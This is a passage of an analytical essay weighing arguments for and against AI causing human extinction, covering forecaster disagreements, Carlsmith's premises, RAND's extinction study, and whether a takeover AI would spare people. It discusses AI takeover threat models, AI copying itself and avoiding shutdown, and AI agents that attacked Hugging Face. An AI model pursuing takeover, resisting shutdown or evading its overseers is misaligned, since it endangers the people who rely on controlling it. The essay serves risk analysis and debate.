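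Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

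The groups disagreed partly about timing, since their estimates were much closer for the next thousand years, though that question also covered severe harms short of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement about this century largely to different expectations about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These expectations reflected broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what more intelligent species have done to others. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and an attack like the one on Hugging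 Face seems closer to that than any essay, although nobody has reported whether it changed their minds.

The researchers chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how ordinary doubters would respond. The concerned participants also put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the study, published in the journal Risk Analysis. Most of the questions won't have answers until 2030.

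Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen something important. It could also mean that people are waiting for one another to change their minds first.

The sceptics' estimates were far lower than the concerned group's, but many sceptics still found their own numbers worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. The two groups may therefore have agreed about whether to act.

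### A long chain of steps

The sceptics' distrust of arguments with many steps has a mathematical basis, since the probabilities of the steps multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build capable AI systems that plan and understand their own strategic position | 65% | 65% |
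| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned ones seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even the original 5% is closer to the extinction claim than it looks, because it allows for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. Without the first two premises, the others multiply to about 10%. But he was estimating the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which people might survive.

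Yudkowsky has complained that breaking a forecast into stages and multiplying their probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should rise. People who forecast in stages often forget this, and they may also leave out other routes to the same result. One of Caplan's readers gave 50% to each of Yudkowsky's four claims, got about 6%, and concluded that we probably had nothing to worry about. Even if 6% were right, it would be high enough to worry about, since most people wouldn't board a plane with that chance of crashing.

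The best reply is that people should keep multiplying but choose the probabilities more carefully. Anyone who gives a single number for the whole story has to allow for the same steps, only less visibly. Psychologists have also found that people make the opposite error, judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Splitting up the story helps to correct that error.

We can check this reasoning by applying it to humanity's survival. If survival also required four things, each with a 65% chance given the ones before it, humanity would have only an 18% chance of surviving. Anyone persuaded by both calculations should conclude that their answer depends on which outcome they divided into steps.

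Bates points out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people can also be very unsure about the probability of each step. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when this uncertainty is large. For example, suppose a disaster requires three steps, and we think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average chance of disaster is 12.5%, but half the time the chance is below 1%. So we could truthfully say that the world is as likely as not to be very safe. But someone deciding what to do doesn't know which world she is in, so for her the chance of disaster is 12.5%.

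### The quality of the published case

Academic critics also worry about untested steps. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 188 different publications and discarded those that mentioned the subject only briefly or otherwise didn't fit. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper.

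Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support. Many papers defined dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Papers often included calculated probabilities and dates, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, money and politics that any advanced AI would depend on. Thorstad was an exception, writing that runaway growth in machine intelligence was an extraordinary claim and needed equally extraordinary evidence.

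These are fair criticisms of the papers, but they apply less well to the extinction claim. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a machine that pursues goals effectively, not a conscious one. Bareis and colleagues mostly refer to "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" without counting how many have each fault. They note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so a review of journals leaves out much of the best material on both sides. Their search also predates the incidents of 2026. Although their review can't show that the extinction claim is false, it is good evidence that peer-reviewed work hasn't made a strong case for it, which gives doubters a reason not to defer to the literature.

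### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore all estimates of existential risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a theory that both sides accept. Scientists can do some of each for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, even a fairly worried superforecaster's estimate was 1%, a third of the typical AI expert's 3%.

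We can't settle this by trusting whoever has the better record, because Narayanan and Kapoor show that records are a poor way to compare forecasters on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. By their rough formula, it would take about ten thousand forecasts to expose a forecaster who never went below 10%, which is still far more than anyone makes about AI.

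Skeptics also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high. People who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and among people who work on AI safety, giving a high number can be a way to show commitment. This is plausible, but selection could also lower the estimates in surveys of AI researchers, since people who think AI will kill everyone may refuse to work on it.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends putting numbers on the risk. Molly Hickman, who worked on the adversarial collaboration and then for the forecasting site Metaculus, says words such as "negligible" mean very different things to different people. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which he thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance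 of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in a hundred thousand, ten times his starting figure. The example is made up, but the error in it supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" throughout.

Hickman also points out that forecasts can respond to news. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasting was impressive, but those forecasters had troop movements to watch and an answer within weeks. Their success is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict an event that has never happened.

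Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about whether the numbers are reliable. They are less convincing when they say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As one of their readers noted, people who think nobody can estimate the risk should be just as unsure about what would raise it. Nielsen also objects that the numbers encourage fatalism. He has heard people at AI companies quote their probability of doom as if it were a weather forecast, even though the outcome depends partly on what they do next.

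### Who is imposing on whom

Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of evidence falls on people who want governments to restrict AI. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the burden on the companies building AI, which they say are exposing billions of people to a danger those people never agreed to. Both sides could accept that whoever imposes something on others has to justify it, but they disagree about whether the companies or the regulators are doing the imposing.

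In other dangerous industries, society has mostly decided that the builders must show that what they build is safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore platforms to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to run. Physicists have also had to defend the safety of their experiments. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* recalls that scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued that any risk of extinction from their work was small, or at worst comparable to natural risks. It calls their arguments naive and says they would meet much stronger resistance today.

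Nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for a superintelligence. An oil company can cite decades of experience with valves and pumps, but an AI company would need to show how its system will behave once it could defeat the people supervising it. Good behaviour before then is weak evidence, as the off-switch example showed. With present methods, a strict rule that builders must prove safety would therefore amount to a ban. That is an advantage if the danger is real, but a serious drawback if it isn't, because people would lose whatever medicines and wealth the technology could have brought them.

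The size of these stakes matters more than who spoke first. If a precaution costs C, removes a share r of a risk with probability p, and the disaster would cost L, it is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive today. The precaution would save 4.8 million lives on average if the risk is 0.12%, the sceptics' median estimate, and 800 million if it is 20%, the concerned group's estimate. Both groups should therefore favour a cheap precaution, such as paying for independent tests of AI systems. They could reasonably disagree about stopping AI development, which would cost far more.

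The formula also suggests that the more someone asks of others, the stronger their proof should have to be. *Big bang, low bar* applies this to a request for attention alone. It criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed warnings about AI as "fearmongering narratives", even though some of the field's leading scientists had made them. The essay takes no side on whether the warnings are correct. It argues that people should need little proof to take such a danger seriously, and that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to be sure enough to dismiss it.

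But a low standard of proof admits many claims. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. If someone invented a one-in-a-million risk to all eight billion people, multiplying the probability by the number of deaths would make removing it worth 8,000 lives, and anyone could easily invent a hundred such risks. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* says that before acting on such a small probability, we should at least be confident that it isn't even lower, and look for other hypotheses that deserve as much attention.

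The extinction claim does better on this test than an invented risk, because it has detailed arguments behind it and many informed people think it has more than a tiny chance of being true. That is enough to justify precautions, though it doesn't make the claim probable.

### Why nobody should expect a proof

Nielsen thinks it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument from people who warn of a threat. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could tell him which materials mattered and how a runaway reaction would lead to an explosion. Nielsen believes the danger from superintelligence is real, but he gives three reasons not to expect a conclusive case for or against it.

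If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it. A doubter will then say the story isn't about superintelligence, or that people could block that route now that they know about it. If the story is vaguer, the doubter can complain that nobody has explained how the deaths would happen.

Publishing a convincing route to catastrophe could also create the danger. The best proof that anyone could cheaply build a world-ending bomb would be working instructions for building one. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that pessimists never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. He sympathised, but thought people should be glad of the vagueness.

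Finally, a strong enough argument that advanced AI would kill everyone would tend to make its own conclusion false, because people would be less willing to build the AI. Similarly, if someone in the early 1940s had shown convincingly that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb.

Nielsen says these obstacles would exist whether or not the fears were well founded. The lack of a proof is therefore weaker evidence against the extinction claim than doubters may think. But it isn't evidence for the claim either, and someone with a baseless theory can also say that his proof is too dangerous to publish.

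The obstacles mainly affect the question of how a superintelligence would kill people. Researchers don't have to give anyone instructions for a weapon to test whether training gives machines goals that nobody intended, or whether machines behave differently when they think no one is watching. Doubters who ask for more evidence on those questions are asking for something that researchers could provide.

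## Why "everyone" is harder to believe than "many"

Someone can accept that a superintelligence would be indifferent or even hostile to people, and would win any fight it started, yet still doubt that it would kill everyone. In *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, Rob Archer (2026), who writes an online newsletter, assumes for the sake of argument that a rogue AI has decided to kill all eight billion people. He still thinks this would be much harder than films make it look. He treats ending civilisation and killing every human being as separate tasks, and most people would probably agree.

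People are numerous, live almost everywhere, and adapt. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* notes that the extinction claim covers even people in the Amazon rainforest, northern Siberia and Antarctica. If a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, a catastrophe that killed 99.99995% of humanity and left 4,000 people alive would not amount to extinction.

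Living far apart helps humanity survive because a disaster that destroys one community may miss another. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities each have a 99% chance of dying out, independently. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance is low mainly because the calculation assumes independence, which is fair for a disaster that nobody is directing but not for an agent that goes looking for survivors.

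### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test this doubt in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

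The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They expected some people to survive even if it launched every warhead in the world, because the explosions couldn't reach everyone and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The RAND team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would also have to find and kill those communities. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

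The team thought people could survive ordinary global warming, even if AI accelerated it. But they judged that someone could make the planet uninhabitable by deliberately overheating it. They called this a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, though they said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

In all these cases, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Present systems fall well short of the last requirement, because their power stations and data centres would soon stop without human workers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing even a loss of control.

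The study neither confirmed nor ruled out extinction, partly because of how the team framed the hypothesis. A single conclusive scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. The team didn't find one that clearly depended on AI, but that doesn't prove that none exists. Vermeer thought someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

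Newspapers have since made the result sound firmer. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) said Vermeer's team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, a stronger claim than any Vermeer made in his own article.

Other experts are more worried about the same dangers. UA.NEWS's *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, particularly to make biological weapons, as possible but improbable causes of extinction within 75 years. The commission went further than RAND on nuclear war, apparently because of the famine that could follow. But its warning about AI concerned people who use it as a weapon, like Nielsen's cultist.

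### Whether anyone has to aim at extinction

Psychology Today's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* finds RAND's first requirement, the aim of causing extinction, the least plausible. The essay divides Yudkowsky and Soares's argument into five steps. In the fourth, superintelligent computers come to want a world without people, who contribute nothing to their goals. The essayist asked ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini to evaluate the scenario, and all four picked this step as the weakest. Their agreement is weak evidence if, as Kauk suspects, chatbots mostly repeat what people have written. The essayist also adds his or her own reasons, but still regards AI safety as a serious problem that governments must address.

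Doubters can combine this with RAND's findings to argue that extinction is so difficult to cause that it would happen only if someone aimed at it, and that a machine would have little reason to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say the fourth step misdescribes their view. On their account, the machine could kill everyone by pursuing something that people can't survive, even if it didn't want a world without people. In the early nineteenth century, billions of passenger pigeons lived across eastern North America. Hardly anyone wanted the species gone, but hunters wanted meat and farmers wanted land, and the last bird died in a zoo in 1914.

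People are far more adaptable than pigeons, and would notice what was happening to them. But RAND's finding that extinction takes deliberate effort comes from studying three threats, all of which are weapons or could be used as weapons. That finding doesn't obviously apply to a machine that kept building until no farmland was left.

### Means that nobody has listed

A month after the report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. In its view, the team had tried to predict what something vastly smarter than themselves would do.

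This is a reasonable objection. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident that he will lose, even if he doesn't know how. If he guards against three ways of losing, he will probably lose in a fourth. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much weaker than a superintelligence, but they still found methods their testers hadn't anticipated.

However, greater intelligence doesn't help in every game. At noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw with anyone. A grandmaster left with only a king can't checkmate a beginner. So the objection depends on whether killing eight billion scattered people is more like chess, with its huge number of possible lines, or more like a game in which the weaker side has a safe defence, and nobody knows which it is. One reader of the Observatory's reply argued that even a superhuman AI would have only limited tools, and asked for one strategy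 that RAND had missed.

The objection is also hard to test. Whenever a study examines a method and finds that it would leave survivors, someone can answer that a superintelligence would think of a better one. The Observatory admits that its scenarios are speculative and calls this an inherently frustrating property of the subject. Readly's *Facing ai extinction* (2023) points out that no one can run a safe experiment to find out whether an AI would kill everyone. Vermeer is right to complain that every prediction of extinction relies on "critical untestable assumptions", but his own study also relies on one, that three familiar threats are a good guide to what a superintelligence could do.

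Researchers can partly assess whether AI could kill everyone without listing the ways it might do so. Unless its goals didn't require it to survive, the AI would have to keep running without the people who maintain it. Researchers can therefore watch for mines, factories and power stations that AI systems can run and repair without human help. This kind of extinction remains far off as long as those do. Their arrival would remove one of the doubters' best arguments, even if nobody had yet described a convincing way to kill everyone.

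### Control first, killing later

The Observatory's better argument is that a machine wouldn't have to kill everyone to win. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once a machine had control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period.

Even a small yearly risk of discovery would add up for scattered survivors. Suppose 1,000 hidden communities survive the takeover, and each has a 1% chance of being discovered in any given year. Any one community has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years, and the chance that all of them are gone by then is about 96%. The survivors could do better only if they founded new communities fast enough to replace the lost ones.

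But the example of Rotterdam can also support the doubters. The Dutch presumably surrendered because they expected most of their people to live, and most did. Control of the country also let the occupiers murder about three-quarters of its Jews, whom they wanted dead. If a machine can win without killing everyone, winning gives it the power to cause extinction but no new reason to do so. Whether everyone dies would then depend on what the machine did with the people who were left.

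### A very small share of the Sun

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others have argued that an AI with even slight regard for people might spare them, because doing so would take very little of its resources. Human bodies are worth almost nothing as raw material, since all the people alive weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. The AI would give up more by leaving people land and sunlight.

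To see how much sunlight is at stake, imagine a sphere around the Sun with a radius equal to Earth's distance from it, d. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4πd². Earth, with a radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share that Earth receives is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost nothing. If the gap couldn't follow Earth around its orbit and had to be a permanent ring, it would cost about 0.004% of the light, which is still very little.

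In the off-switch example, an agent certain of success would leave people alone only if it valued the harm to them at 9% or more of its goal. Here, the agent only has to value people's survival more than one two-billionth of its income. Even if developers get alignment badly wrong, their machine might spare people if it picks up a trace of decency from human writing.

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even though that is a tiny share of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The same share of his fortune is $77.18, and he won't send you that much just because he can easily afford it.

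That is a good reply to the claim Yudkowsky was answering, that Earth is safe because the solar system is big, but a much weaker reply to Christiano. Arnault may ignore a stranger who wants $77, but he would surely pay it to stop eight billion people from dying, because he cares about them at least a little. In the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same essay on another site, a reader likewise accepted the conclusion for superintelligences that don't care about people. The main point in dispute is whether they would care at all, and we can't settle that from the size of the Sun.

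A machine might also want more than the Sun's light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. A machine that wanted as much computing as possible might therefore take the Sun apart, in which case a gap in the collectors would help no one.

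Even then, keeping people alive would take few resources. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries energy equivalent to about 2 kg of mass a second. Replacing it with artificial light powered by hydrogen fusion would use about 280 kg of hydrogen a second if no energy were wasted. Over a billion years, that comes to about one part in 200 billion of the Sun's mass. The engineering might be far less efficient, but even a thousand times as much hydrogen would be a tiny fraction of the Sun's mass.

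### Regard that people wouldn't want

Soares also replies that an AI that cared slightly about people might not let them live as they wish. People are fond of wolves in a way, but they bred some of them into pugs. A machine with a faint liking for humans might keep a few hundred in something like a zoo, or breed people who were easier to please. It might also preserve everyone only as detailed brain scans.

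This makes Christiano's argument much less comforting, but it doesn't show that everyone would die. If a few hundred people live on in captivity, humanity isn't extinct. The scans are a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether a copy of someone's mind would be that person, and most of the people concerned would probably say they had been killed. Christiano's side can also answer that a machine that cared about people at all might care about what they want, because human wishes are so prominent in the writing it learned from. That seems possible, though nobody has shown it.

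### The cost of people during the struggle

The sunlight calculation is about a machine that has already won. Before then, leaving people alive could mean giving up far more, because they might shut the machine down or build a rival superintelligence. In the off-switch example, the agent achieved 9% less of its goal because people could interfere, and that loss is about 200 million times the share of the Sun's light that Earth receives. The 9% is made up, but the gap is so large that a machine could easily value people enough to spare them after its victory but not during the fight.

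Earth is also the only planet a new superintelligence would have. It might eventually draw on the whole Sun, but at first it would compete with people for land and electricity. Soares adds that living things contain energy. He has guessed from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, the machine would gain about ten days' worth of sunlight, once. A machine in a desperate hurry might want that, but one that expects to last for millions of years would lose very little by waiting for the sunlight instead.

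A doubter can reply that a fight with humans never gives the machine a good reason to kill everyone. While it depends on people for electricity and repairs, it would destroy itself by killing them. Once it has its own industry and defences, they can't threaten it. This argument assumes that people stop being a threat at the same moment that the machine stops needing them. There might be months or years when the machine could manage without people but they could still build a competitor.

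Even then, killing everyone might not be the easiest way to stop them. The machine could take control of the factories that make advanced chips, or disable weapons, and leave most people alive. The more capable the machine, the more options like these it would have. A machine that could barely win seems more likely to use the most destructive methods available, but it would also be less able to kill everyone.

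Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, weighs these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He concludes that if misaligned AIs take over, large fractions of humanity will die but extinction seems unlikely. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He takes the danger of a takeover seriously, so his doubt about extinction can't come from a general reluctance to believe in dangerous AI.

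### What the survivors would have left

If the doubters are right about this step but the rest of the extinction claim holds, extinction becomes less likely but losing control does not. Suppose a superintelligence has an 80% chance of having the wrong goals, and a machine with the wrong goals has an 80% chance of gaining the upper hand. The chance of losing control to it is then 64%. If a machine that gained the upper hand would kill everyone 90% of the time, the chance of extinction is about 58%. If it would do so only 10% of the time, the chance of extinction is about 6%.

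A takeover that left survivors could still kill billions of people. Greenblatt compares expecting 25% of people to die in a takeover with expecting 90% to die. With eight billion people alive, that is two billion deaths compared with 7.2 billion. He thinks this difference, or the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of literal extinction, shouldn't change what anyone does very much. That seems right for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover.

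The distinction matters more when people choose between precautions. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people would lose too many benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on globe-heating chemicals, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. All four could save lives. The first three would also make it harder for anyone to kill on a huge scale, but they would do less to stop a machine that took control by deception or by making itself indispensable, as the Observatory fears. Similarly, a remote shelter could protect people from a plague but not from a machine with centuries to look for them.

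Some people at RAND also worry about losses that don't involve mass killing. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux says AI could be a slow-moving catastrophe that would wear away the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives, even without superintelligence. The Debrief quotes him as saying that the existential risk could be the end of meaningful human activity, even if humans survived. His colleague Jonathan Welburn expects the worst case to last for generations but not necessarily forever, because people could still change their policies.

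That hope depends on people keeping the power to change course. Even a few thousand survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic could begin to rebuild, because the disaster would be over. Billions might survive an AI takeover, but the AI would still be there. It would decide how much land and freedom they had, and it could take those away later if its plans changed.
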